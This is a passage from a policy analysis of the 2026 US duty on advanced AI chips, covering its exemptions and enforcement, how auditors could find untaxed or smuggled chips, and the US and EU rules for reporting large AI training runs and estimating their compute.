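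The ban on refunds matters most for chips that are imported only to be re-exported. On the day the duty took effect, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began reviewing applications to sell the H200 and similar chips to China case by case, instead of under a presumption of denial. The new policy, in BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. It applies only to exports from the United States, so an H200 shipped to China directly from a factory in Taiwan still faces the presumption of denial.

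Before a chip can leave for China, an independent laboratory must confirm that its TPP, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and connection speed to other chips are no higher than the licence application states. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial stake in the sale. It must review every shipment but may test only a sample, which it must choose itself. The exporter then sends the laboratory's certificate to BIS. For each chip model, the total TPP sold in China may not exceed half the total sold for use in the United States.

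A chip made in Taiwan is shipped to the United States, where the importer pays a 25% duty and a laboratory tests the chip before it is shipped back across the Pacific. None of the seven exemptions applies, because the chip will not be used in the United States. White & Case interprets the duty as a way to carry out President Trump's earlier announcement that the government would receive 25% of these sales. The testing must take place in the "customs territory" of the United States, which excludes foreign-trade zones. Otherwise, an exporter could test the chips in a zone and ship them on without paying the duty.

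If a Chinese customer ordered 10,000 H200s at $30,000 each and the importer declared that price, the duty would be $75 million. If Nvidia imported the chips and declared the price it paid its manufacturers, the government would receive much less than a quarter of the sale price. The older H100 would have to make the same journey and pass the same test, but no duty would be due because its memory is too slow to fall within the range the duty covers.

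The duty is easiest to enforce when the importer needs an export licence, because BIS already has a file with the number of chips, their specifications and their destination, which CBP could match against the customs entry. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year and estimated the paperwork at roughly 30 minutes each. That estimate can't include much of the work, because the applicant also has to show that the sale will not delay American orders, describe the customer's security and list certain remote users.

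### Seven uses that customs cannot see

The duty on chips that stay in the country depends on how the buyer will use them. The second column of the table below lists the seven exempt uses, all in the United States. The third column is a judgement about which documents would settle a doubtful claim, since neither the proclamation nor CBP's filing instructions list any.

| Heading | Exempt use | What could settle a doubtful claim |
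|---|---|---|
| 9903.79.03 | Data centers that need more than 100 megawatts of new load for AI | Grid connection agreement, site plans, delivery records |
| 9903.79.04 | Repairs and replacements | Serial numbers of the failed parts |
| 9903.79.05 | Research and development | Project records, logs of what the chips ran |
| 9903.79.06 | Startups | Company accounts |
| 9903.79.07 | Consumer electronics outside data centers, including gaming, workstations and cars | Sales records for the finished products |
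| 9903.79.08 | Civil industry outside data centers, such as factory robots | Customer contracts |
| 9903.79.09 | Public sector | Government contract |

The proclamation in the Federal Register also lets the Secretary of Commerce exempt other uses that strengthen the American technology supply chain. The Secretary can require end-use certificates by publishing a notice. Gastelum wrote in August 2026 that the nine headings had not changed since the government issued them.

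Older tariff rules suggest what such certificates might involve. For some goods, such as farm machinery, the duty has long depended on actual use. The importer declares the intended use on entry, keeps records, and has three years to prove that use. CBP does not finalize the duty in the meantime. White & Case cites these rules as a comparison, but the January instructions do not adopt them.

Without official instructions, importers have had to rely on their advisers. EY's *US Section 232 proclamation imposes 25% tariff on certain semiconductors* (2026) recommends that they set up their own certification and record-keeping, and keep chips for exempt uses separate from the rest. Gastelum advises having the manufacturer's specification sheet and a statement of use, signed by whoever decides the use, on file before the goods arrive. The statement should concern the particular shipment, since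 a general description of the company's business doesn't show where those chips are going. Joffroy's brokers often find that the employees who file customs entries are not the ones who know or decide what the chips are for.

A signed statement gives CBP someone to hold responsible, but CBP still can't see how the chip is used. At the dock, an H200 for a gaming workstation looks the same as one for a data center, and the chip may be moved later. Neither the proclamation nor the filing instructions set a minimum period of use, or a procedure for collecting the duty if an importer changes its plans. A buyer could install H200s in an exempt data center, run them for six months and then sell them to someone who would not have qualified.

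The exemption for research and development would be particularly hard to police. Its definition covers any "systematic application of knowledge" toward useful services or methods, which easily includes training an AI model. Running a finished model for paying customers fits less well, but developers do both on the same kind of chips, and sometimes on the same chips in a single day. Mixed claims could be common, since Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 computation about evenly between the two. The proclamation does not specify what share of use must be research to qualify. If CBP chose a share, it would need logs of what each cluster ran, the same records a licensing office would demand to find large training runs.

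The exemptions that depend on who the buyer is are easier to check. The government exemption depends on whether a contract exists. The startup exemption uses the securities-law definition of an "emerging growth company", which mainly requires annual revenue below about $1.2 billion. An accountant can confirm that figure. But the definition doesn't limit how many chips the company may buy, so a young AI developer with billions of dollars from investors and few customers could plausibly import a very large cluster without paying the levy.

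### The 100-megawatt line

The data center exemption looks more objective than the research exemption because it sets a numerical threshold. An eight-chip H200 server draws up to about 10.2 kilowatts. The example cluster's 12,500 servers would therefore need about 127 megawatts, which is above the threshold, so the buyer could claim the exemption and pay nothing. A site with 60,000 of the same chips would need about 76 megawatts. It could not claim this exemption, and if no other applied, it would owe $450 million on the accelerators alone.

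At 10.2 kilowatts per server, the exemption threshold is about 78,400 chips, and a buyer just below it has a strong incentive to grow. The owner of the 60,000-chip site could buy another 18,432 accelerators for $553 million and save the $450 million in duty, so the extra chips would cost it about $5,600 each. Any buyer that planned on more than about 62,700 chips would spend less on accelerators by going up to the threshold, though it would also need servers and electricity for the extra chips. This works against the aims of a government that wants to slow frontier AI, because it exempts the largest training clusters and gives owners of medium-sized ones a reason to expand.

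The buyer doesn't necessarily have to buy the chips, however. It could also exaggerate its plans. A data center usually opens in stages, and the first servers may arrive when the site has 20 megawatts of power and a drawing that shows 150. The customs officer would have to judge the drawing. The definition also leaves several questions open:

- Does cooling count? A 60,000-chip site that used 30% more electricity for cooling and other equipment would need about 99.5 megawatts.
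- What is "new" load? An operator that replaced old servers with H200s in an existing building might add very little.
- How much of the load has to be "dedicated" to AI, and for how long?

A utility could confirm the size of a grid connection but not that the operator uses the power for AI. The exemption also covers simulation and synthetic data generation, which use the same servers. CBP would have to ask the operator or inspect the site. It has not published how many data center claims it has checked, so it's unclear whether anyone does this now.

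### What the duty has raised

The duty has raised very little from the main flow of AI hardware. Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, reports that $143.2 billion of computer processing units entered the United States in the first half of 2026 with little or no duty paid. A quarter of that sum is $35.8 billion.

The data center exemption, which Hsiao credits for the low revenue, is only part of the explanation. The bands would have excluded most of the potential revenue anyway. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which the large data centers were buying in 2026, are too fast for either band and enter under 9903.79.02 without any claim about use. The $143.2 billion also includes servers with no accelerators. If the government had dropped all seven exemptions and kept the bands, revenue would have been higher, but probably still far below $35.8 billion.

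The proclamation presented the January duty as a first phase. For the second phase, to follow trade negotiations, the Secretary of Commerce had recommended broader tariffs at a "significant" rate, with relief for companies that invest in American chip production. The Commerce Department also had to give the president a review of data center chips by July 1, 2026. In August, The Next Web's *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* noted that neither the review nor details of the relief had been made public.

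Reports of a wider tariff followed late that month. The Korean news story *美, 반도체·서버·노트북에 추가 관세 검토* (정, 2026) describes plans to impose duties on chips, servers and laptops in stages, with exemptions that depend on how much a foreign company invests in the United States. Officials had not settled the rate or the criteria. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration weighs expanding chip tariffs to laptops, consoles, and servers* raised the possibility that the data center exemption would be removed. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed in September that the administration was drafting a tariff. The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026) quotes him as calling it "targeted", with no duty for companies that produce in the United States, while Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts* describes a broad tariff that exempts companies that commit to American manufacturing.

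If the levy exempted companies that promise to build factories, CBP would not have to determine what each chip is for. It would need a list of qualifying companies and perhaps a yearly allowance for each. The Commerce Department would still have to monitor construction sites for several years to check whether the companies were keeping that promise.

The US is preparing a separate set of tariffs under Section 301. On November 25, the Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR, 2026) determined that 14 economies had unreasonable policies on excess manufacturing capacity. The draft rates include 15% for Taiwan and 35% for Vietnam (Newsroom America, *USTR Proposes Section 301 Capacity Tariffs on 14 Economies*, 2026). USTR has not yet made a finding on Mexico. None of these tariffs were in effect in early December, and requests to speak at the hearings are due by January 5, 2027.

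Most AI hardware would escape these tariffs too, at least under the draft for Taiwan. According to the Taiwanese report *301草案細節曝光 AI伺服器擬豁免* (羅, 2026), the draft exempts servers, processing units and integrated circuits, but exempts power supplies, batteries and fans only if they are for civil aircraft. A complete Taiwanese server would therefore enter free of the new tariff, while an American assembler would pay it on fans and power supplies imported separately. The January duty has the opposite effect because it taxes finished machines but not bare chips.

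### The industry's objection and the case for a uniform levy

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Google and Meta, wants the government to keep the data center exemption in any future tariff. It estimates that a 25% duty on chips and servers would act as a 15.6% tax on building a data center. It gets this figure by multiplying the duty by computing equipment's share of the building cost (78%) and the share of that equipment that the United States imports (80%). From this, CCIA's October 2026 paper concludes that about $900 billion of planned investment between 2027 and 2031 would be at risk, or roughly $180 billion a year.

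The 15.6% is reasonable as a rough figure for a duty with no bands and no exemptions, though The Next Web points out that the 80% import share is an estimate, not a customs statistic, and that CCIA represents the companies that would pay. The $180 billion is much less reliable. CCIA's estimate in June was $90 billion a year, and it doubled mainly because CCIA assumed more planned construction and used a later period. Both estimates depend on how many projects companies would cancel, delay or move abroad. In June, CCIA assumed this would affect about 20% of planned capacity, or roughly 1.3% for every 1% rise in cost. Developers that are racing one another and can't get enough chips might well absorb more of the tax than CCIA assumed.

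The objection is also weaker against a levy meant to slow AI development, since fewer data centers would be the intended result. But such a levy would fail to the extent that projects moved abroad, because their training would continue outside the country's reach.

CCIA would also drop the 100-megawatt floor and exempt all equipment for American data centers. This would end disputes about load and remove the incentive to make data centers large enough to reach the threshold. The duty would then tax almost nothing except chips bound for China. Officials would still need to know that each chip had gone to a data center and stayed in the country.

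A uniform levy would apply to every accelerator above a TPP floor, regardless of the buyer, so CBP would not need to determine how the chips would be used. The importer of the example cluster would need the tariff classification, Nvidia's specification sheet and the invoices, all of which CBP could check without visiting a data center. If the levy were a fixed charge per TPP point, the invoices would matter much less, as would disputes over consigned parts and the price Nvidia pays its manufacturers.

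A uniform levy would be hard on some buyers. A university laboratory would pay the same rate as a frontier developer, and an operator that replaced a failed chip outside its warranty would pay twice for the same capacity. The legislature could help these buyers with grants or credits from an agency that already deals with them, such as the one that funds the laboratory's research. Only buyers that applied for help would need their chip use checked, and customs officers would not have to do the checking.

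The main difficulty is keeping the levy uniform. The January proclamation applied the duty to a very narrow range of chips and still created seven exemptions on its first day. A levy on the $143.2 billion would give many more companies a reason to ask for exemptions.

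## Finding chips on which no tax was paid

Customs officers and tax clerks see only the chips that somebody declares. To find the rest, an auditor has to compare tax records with the records of other companies that handled the chips. AI chips suit this method fairly well because each one passes through several companies that bill one another for it.

### Five counts of the same chips

The auditor compares the number of dies that fabs made and the numbers of chips that packagers finished, designers sold, customs recorded as imports and data centers installed. At each step, the auditor subtracts any part of the difference that has an innocent explanation, such as scrap or stock, and investigates the rest.

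The table covers one year for an imaginary designer with one new chip model, with one die per chip. The levy is $7,500 per chip with no exemptions. All the figures are invented, but the stock at each stage fits Epoch AI's estimate that fabrication, packaging and shipment are about eight weeks apart.

| Count | Chips | Innocent reasons for the difference from the row above | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
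| Good dies the fab shipped | 1,390,000 | | |
| Chips the packager finished | 1,190,000 | 160,000 in production; 38,000 scrapped | 2,000 missing |
| Chips the designer sold | 1,030,000 | 160,000 in testing or stock | None |
| Chips customs recorded | 700,000 | 290,000 delivered abroad; 25,000 in transit or in foreign-trade zones | 15,000 missing |
| Chips in American data centers | 710,000 | None | 10,000 extra |

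The 2,000 missing dies may be a counting error, or someone may have had them packaged elsewhere. The bottom two rows matter more. American data centers hold 10,000 chips that customs never recorded, so somebody owes about $75 million in tax on them. The other 5,000 chips missing at the border may be in a warehouse, or a buyer may have diverted them to another country, in which case no import duty is due on them. Without the data center count, the auditor couldn't tell how much of the gap represented unpaid tax.

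The customs and sales figures have to cover the same period. This designer sells about 20,000 chips a week, so if the customs figures stopped one week before the sales figures, the auditor would see a false gap larger than the real one. The auditor also has to know how many dies go into each model, since Nvidia's newer B200 uses two.

Nvidia has made a similar comparison at Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, according to press reports quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), but Nvidia's staff catalogued the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The gap is a strong reason to investigate but doesn't prove diversion, and Epoch AI's calculations include the possibility that none of the chips went to China.

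### Records that officials have and records they lack

American officials could fill in only parts of the table today. The fabs' quarterly reports to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) leave out the largest designers. Customs has the number and value of declared machines, but not the number of accelerators inside them. Exporters file the details of each shipment electronically, and BIS, customs and the Census Bureau can all see the filings.

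*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) notes that export records show total past shipments, not what a site holds now. The general record-keeping rules for exports don't cover inventory logs, but BIS requires data centers in its "validated end user" programme to keep them and to report twice a year.

For a levy, the legislature would have to require every fab and packager to report counts by model, every designer to report sales by destination, and data centers to report inventories. The most useful addition would be to list each accelerator's serial number on the customs entry. The auditor could then look up any installed chip and see whether anyone had paid the levy on it.

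Serial numbers also let the auditor check a sample instead of every chip. If 1% of the chips in the example cluster, or 1,000 of them, had entered untaxed, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. The chance of missing them all is 0.99^300, or roughly 5%. The auditor must choose the sample and make sure that the serial numbers are genuine.

A register of owners would keep the list current as companies sold, moved or scrapped chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates chip registers as "near-term", meaning they need engineering work but no fundamental research. Avellar and Grunewald want BIS to run one, though they doubt that all resellers and governments would cooperate. The nearest public substitute, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, relies on company disclosures and analysts' estimates, which are good enough for research but not for calculating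 a tax bill.

Most of the register would be easy to fill, because Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held an estimated 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smaller owners would be harder to track. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reports on an investigation that found some American companies with Chinese owners had leased or sold their chips to companies in Southeast Asia. A list of first buyers would still show those chips in the United States.

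### Chips declared wrongly

An importer can underpay on goods it declares by using the wrong tariff heading, stating too low a value or claiming a false use. The five counts are most useful for catching wrong headings. If a designer sold 800 H200s to an importer that declared only machines outside the taxable range, the auditor can see the mismatch at once.

The counts cover only quantities, so an auditor can't use them to detect an understated value, and they are almost no help in detecting a false claim about how chips are used. If an importer claims the research exemption for chips that serve paying customers, the quantities still match at every stage, and the auditor has no discrepancy to investigate.

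### What export smuggling says about smuggling past a tax

The best evidence on smuggled AI chips comes from American controls on chip exports to China. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents (90% range 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China by the end of 2025, about 3% of the world's stock. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, though courts have not tested most of the allegations.

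The rest of the estimate depends on how much smuggling goes undetected. One of Epoch AI's two methods starts from the alleged cases and assumes they are about a quarter of the total. The other multiplies the number of Chinese dealers by the volume each one handles. The middle estimates, about 530,000 and 700,000, are close enough to give some reassurance, but both methods have very wide ranges. The assumed detection rate also draws on research into tax evasion, so citing it as evidence about evasion of a chip tax would be circular.

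The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) used similar market evidence for an earlier estimate. Its researchers found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. According to Epoch AI, CNAS estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000.

Prosecutors have since brought more cases. In August 2026, Taiwan charged nine people, including an Nvidia manager, in a case involving 130 servers containing advanced Nvidia chips, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). In October, the US Department of Justice announced an indictment alleging false paperwork and shipments through third countries (*California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer*, 2026).

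Trade statistics can point to smuggling that no prosecutor has found. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, compared the two countries' records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. This gap doesn't prove smuggling, because countries can value or classify the same goods differently. C4ADS (2026), a research group that studies illicit networks, counted only chips explicitly mentioned in documents and trade records, and identified 50 diverted shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, worth only $13.4 million.

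These totals would be a poor forecast of tax evasion. Chips that go from Taiwan to China through Malaysia never enter the United States, so no American import duty is due on them. The rewards also differ. In two schemes that Epoch AI lists, servers with a factory price of $180 million sold for $230 million, a 28% markup, and chips worth $50 million sold for $103 million, a 106% markup. Evading a 25% levy would save the smuggler and the buyer 25% between them. The buyer could also avoid the legal risk by paying the tax, whereas the Chinese buyers often had no legal way to get the same chips.

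Large American data center owners also need invoices for their accountants and lenders, and support from the manufacturer. Smuggling to avoid a 25% levy would therefore probably be rarer than smuggling to evade the export ban, and more of the lost tax would come from wrong declarations. With a 100% levy, the reward for smuggling would be close to the larger of the two markups, so this reasoning would be much less reassuring.

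The smugglers' methods are a better guide to tax evasion than the smuggling figures. American prosecutors allege that three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro shipped real servers to China and showed inspectors non-working replicas with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. A data center operator could similarly show an auditor replicas bearing the serial numbers of chips on which it had paid tax.

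### Counting and locating the chips themselves

Avellar and Grunewald review ten ways to check compliance with export controls, all of which they think governments could introduce within about a year. Six of the ten count or locate chips. The ratings below are Avellar and Grunewald's judgements, not test results.

| Method | What happens | Maturity | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document checks | An auditor traces a sample of chips through contracts, shipping papers and warehouse records | Relatively established | Low |
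| On-site inspection | Inspectors visit and compare serial numbers with the records | Established | High |
| Remote video inspection | Fixed cameras show inspectors the equipment | Relatively established | Medium |
| Directed video walkthrough | Staff carry a camera where the auditor tells them | Relatively established | Medium |
| Random return requests | The owner must send in a chosen chip, perhaps within 24 to 48 hours | Novel | High |
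| Delay-based location | Servers at known places time the chip's replies | Novel | High |

Return requests need not be very disruptive, because some chips have to be replaced anyway. A study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs found that about 0.45% needed replacement each year, which would be some 450 a year in the example cluster. But researchers at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) judged mail-in inspections insufficiently secure. They concluded that only physical inspection and delay-based location are currently verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, the four criteria they used. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, physical inspection never found more diverted chips per dollar than delay-based location. CSET's Jacob Feldgoise explains the results to Tavenner (2026) in *Should We Track AI Chips?*

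The delay method relies on the speed of signals in optical fibre, about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip answers a server in 10 milliseconds, its signal has had 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. A key stored inside the chip proves which chip replied. An operator can make a chip look farther away by slowing its replies. Faster private lines can make it look closer than replies over the ordinary internet would suggest, and an attacker who controls the timing server can falsify the result. Nvidia is developing the technology for its Blackwell chips.

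The method works only when a chip is running and connected to a network, so it cannot find one packed in a crate. To track chips in transit, American authorities have secretly put tracking devices in some high-risk shipments, according to Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025).

Location checks would help a tax office less than they help an export office, because a chip's location doesn't show whether anyone paid tax on it. They would be most useful if the levy exempted exports. The tax office could then require chips sold untaxed for use in Malaysia to respond to a server there within a time limit that a chip in Ohio would be too far away to meet.

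### Data centers built abroad

These checks work only for chips that are supposed to be in the country, and a company can legally avoid an import levy by building its data center abroad. Epoch AI estimates from customs and production data that 72% of the AI computing capacity added since 2022 is in the United States. An American import duty would not reach the other 28%. By comparison, smugglers moved roughly 3% of the world's stock to China. Companies already had many reasons to build abroad, and a levy would give them another.

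The example buyer would have a strong reason to avoid the levy. At an assumed $80 per megawatt-hour, four years of electricity for its 127 megawatts of servers would cost about $360 million, roughly half the $750 million levy on its chips. If it built in a country with no levy, it could train the same model there and send the finished file home without going through customs.

Renting abroad is even easier, because the developer doesn't have to move any chips. Fortune (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, to train models on Nvidia chips there and take the models back to China. A small country that taxed accelerators would face the same problem with its own developers, many of whom probably rent computing from foreign data centers already.

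The United States can use export licences to restrict some building of data centers abroad. In November 2026 it began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). But EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) notes an exception for buyers headquartered in the United States. Those companies are the most likely to move a data center to avoid an American levy.

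### Taxing the designer's worldwide sales

A levy on designers could cover every chip they sell, wherever the buyer installs it. If the designer passed on the whole charge, the example buyer would pay the same $750 million in Malaysia as in Texas. In the invented audit above, the levy would apply to 1,030,000 chips instead of 700,000, and revenue would rise from $5.25 billion to about $7.7 billion.

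The auditor would need only the first three counts, because the tax would be due before the chips reached a border. Nobody would have to prove that a chip had left the country or stayed there, and the designer would already owe tax on any chips a smuggler bought from a distributor. Outsiders could roughly check the designer's return against Epoch AI's estimates of worldwide chip sales, which are based on financial reports and other disclosures.

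Hardly any government except the American one could collect much this way, because the largest designers are American. Huawei would be outside the American tax, but Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4% as much AI computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026, so few foreign buyers could switch to its chips soon. Importers would still have to pay the tax on foreign designers' chips. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so lawyers would have to settle how the tax could apply to exported chips.

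If the law taxed only sales by American companies, a designer could avoid the tax by licensing its chip design to a foreign subsidiary and having the subsidiary sell the chips. The law would have to cover all chips made from the group's designs, whichever company sold them, and count the chips that Google and Amazon keep for themselves. The packagers' records would be the best evidence for both kinds of chips. Most of those records are in Taiwan, so the tax office would depend on the packagers or the Taiwanese government to provide them.

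## Getting training runs reported

Officials can use customs entries and packagers' invoices to learn how many accelerators exist and roughly where they are, but not whether a developer is about to train a very large model. The developer knows this months ahead, so the simplest way for a government to find out is to make the developer report it. The United States drafted such a rule in 2024 but never finished it. The European Union has a reporting duty in force, while California and New York require something weaker. None of these rules makes a developer ask permission to train.

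### The American draft of 2024

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models". These are large, broadly trained models that could seriously threaten security, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons. BIS, the department's export control office, sent a mandatory survey to known developers in January 2024. That September, it published a proposed rule for regular reporting in the Federal Register (2024). BIS relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information from industries that matter to national defense.

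Either of two activities would have triggered a report:

- a training run of more than 10^26 operations
- acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a cluster that could in theory perform more than 10^20 operations per second for AI training, with its machines linked at more than 300 gigabits per second

The reporting requirement would have covered American companies and their foreign branches, American citizens and permanent residents, and anyone in the United States. An American developer would have had to report a training run in Malaysia, even though no American import duty would apply to the chips there.

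The second trigger also applied to companies that own chips but don't train models. If the example buyer rented its chips, the cloud company would report the cluster and the buyer would report the run. BIS could then compare the two reports, much as a tax auditor compares a fab's count of dies with a packager's count of chips.

The example cluster could fall on either side of the 10^20 line, depending on the number format. At 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, 100,000 H200s reach 9.9 × 10^19, just under the line. On 8-bit numbers they reach 1.98 × 10^20, almost double it. The draft excluded the sparsity shortcut but didn't name a format. The phrase "theoretical maximum" suggests the faster 8-bit format, but a company that trained in 16-bit could point to the words "for AI training". Even in 16-bit, about 1,000 more chips would put the cluster over the line.

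A buyer could also try to split the cluster. Under the draft, machines belonged to one cluster if fast links joined them directly or through other machines. Two halls of 50,000 chips with only a slower link between them would count as two clusters, each at 9.9 × 10^19 even in 8-bit. But training one model across the slower link is harder, and the buyer would still have to report the run.

### From notice to answers

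Companies would have emailed notices to BIS by April 15, July 15, October 15 and January 15, each covering plans for the following six months. The notice only had to identify the activity. BIS would then have sent detailed questions, which the company had 30 calendar days to answer. If BIS found a notice or an answer incomplete, the company had 14 days to resubmit it. Replies to questions that only sought to clarify an earlier answer were due in seven days, unless BIS granted an extension.

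The questions had to cover four subjects:

- training under way or planned, including the physical and digital security of the training process
- who owns and holds the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and how the company protects them from theft
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model fail or cause harm, and what the company did in response
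- anything else that bears on safety, reliability or national security

BIS was particularly interested in red-team tests of whether a model could help make biological weapons, find and exploit software vulnerabilities, influence events, or copy itself. The executive order also called for reports on the existence, location and total computing power of clusters.

A company with nothing further to report would still have had to confirm this every quarter until it had done so for seven quarters in a row. This requirement is sensible because for almost two years BIS could have told a company that had stopped training large models from one that had forgotten to file.

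The quarterly calendar was a weaker part of the design. A developer that decided on April 16 to start a 90-day run immediately would finish on July 14, one day before its next notice was due. Most developers plan much further ahead, but one that already had the chips could legally do this.

When it published the draft, BIS estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology companies. The draft gave BIS no power to delay or forbid a training run.

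No company has had to file a quarterly notice. President Trump revoked the executive order on January 20, 2025, before BIS had issued a final rule (Baker McKenzie, *United States*). The rulemaking stopped that day, as did the requirement that companies submit their safety test results (IAPP, *Trump rescinds Biden's AI safety executive order*). Three days later, a new order directed the president's advisers to identify actions under the old one that conflicted with the new policy (National Law Review, *The Impact of AI Executive Order's Revocation Remains Uncertain*). The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation described the proposal as paused until the new administration had reviewed it.

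### Notification in the European Union

The EU's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, since August 2025. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission's (2025) guidelines say that a model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or produce images or video from text. Above 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that the model has "high-impact capabilities". This puts it in a class with stricter rules, models with "systemic risk", and the developer must notify the Commission.

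The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the day the model passes the threshold or the day the developer learns that it will, whichever comes first. Including the second date closes the gap in the American reporting schedule. Because developers allocate chips before training starts, the Commission expects them to estimate the total computation before the main run and notify it then if the estimate exceeds the threshold. A developer whose estimate falls below the threshold must track the computation it actually uses, including any training after release.

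In a short notification, the developer gives the training total to two significant figures and explains how it made the estimate. The example buyer would not have to state where its chips are, who holds the weights or how the model did in tests. The Act deals with these matters through separate duties to assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model and its physical infrastructure from attack, and report serious incidents.

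A developer can argue in its notification that its model is exceptional and poses no systemic risk. It has to prove this with evidence such as actual or forecast benchmark results, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission does not accept existing or planned safeguards as an argument. The example buyer would have little chance of succeeding, because its run is about 27 times the threshold and the Commission considers how far a run exceeds it.

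The Act applies to developers anywhere in the world that supply a model in the EU, so a company that kept its model off the European market would have nothing to file. Keeping a model in-house may not exempt a company, because the guidelines treat a model as on the market if the company uses it internally for work essential to a product it supplies to others. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that unreleased models are out of scope.

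For the first year, the Commission couldn't fine anyone under these rules. Its AI Office relied on technical talks with developers, which the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* still calls its "first tool of choice". Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has also been able to demand information and access to a model, order a developer to reduce risks, and have a model withdrawn from the market. It can fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Digital Omnibus law postponed the Act's rules on high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, as Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains, but didn't change the dates for the duties on large models. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

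The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. All these inquiries concern existing models. Developers don't need approval to start a training run or release the resulting model.

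### Estimating the size of a run

The Commission's guidelines allow two methods of estimating training compute. The first starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the duration in seconds, H the peak speed of each chip in FLOP per second, and U the utilisation, which is the share of that peak the chips achieve on average. For the example cluster, with utilisation of 35%, slightly more than the third assumed earlier, this gives:

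100,000 × 7,776,000 × 990 trillion × 0.35 ≈ 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP

Both the guidelines and the American draft count every operation equally, whatever its number format, so the total would double if the same chips trained in 8-bit at the same utilisation.

| Example cluster | 16-bit | 8-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed, operations per second | 9.9 × 10^19 | 1.98 × 10^20 |
| Total for 90 days at 35% | 2.7 × 10^26 | 5.4 × 10^26 |
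| Passes 10^25 | On day 4 | On day 2 |
| Passes 10^26 | After about 33 days | After about 17 days |

An official could check N and H against invoices and a data sheet, and L against the developer's plans or electricity bills. Utilisation is the hardest to check from outside. The Commission used 50% in its worked examples, which would raise the 16-bit total to about 3.8 × 10^26. For a cluster this large the uncertainty hardly matters, because the run would exceed 10^26 at any utilisation above 13%. But a 90-day run on 30,000 H200s would fall below 10^26 at 40% utilisation (9.2 × 10^25) and above it at 45% (1.04 × 10^26).

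The second method starts from the model. For many large language models:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters, the model's adjustable numbers, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out how the parameters should change. A model with one trillion parameters, trained on 45 trillion tokens, would take 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP, the same as the example run. If a developer supplied both estimates, officials could compare them. However, the formula is only reliable for dense models, which use all their parameters on every token.

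The guidelines accept an estimate that the developer believes is accurate within 30%. If the example buyer reported 2.7 × 10^26, the true figure could be anywhere from 1.9 to 3.5 × 10^26. The margin is a bigger problem near a threshold. A developer could honestly estimate 9 × 10^24, conclude that it had nothing to notify, and finish at 1.1 × 10^25. It would then have two weeks to notify, if it had kept measuring.

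Under the American draft, companies would have had to count one multiply-accumulate as two operations, which is the convention in chip data sheets. A company that counted it as one would have halved its reported total.

### What counts towards the total

The Commission's general rule is to count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. Its guidelines specify how to treat most common cases, though the Commission warns that the list of exclusions may change.

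| Computation | Included in the EU total? |
|---|---|
| The main run and the developer's own later fine-tuning | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning, where the model practises tasks and its weights change with the results | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples that the developer discards | Yes |
| Training older weights that the developer merges into the model or starts from | Yes |
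| Generating synthetic data that anyone can access | No |
| Evaluations and red-team tests | No |
| Experiments that only teach the staff something | No |
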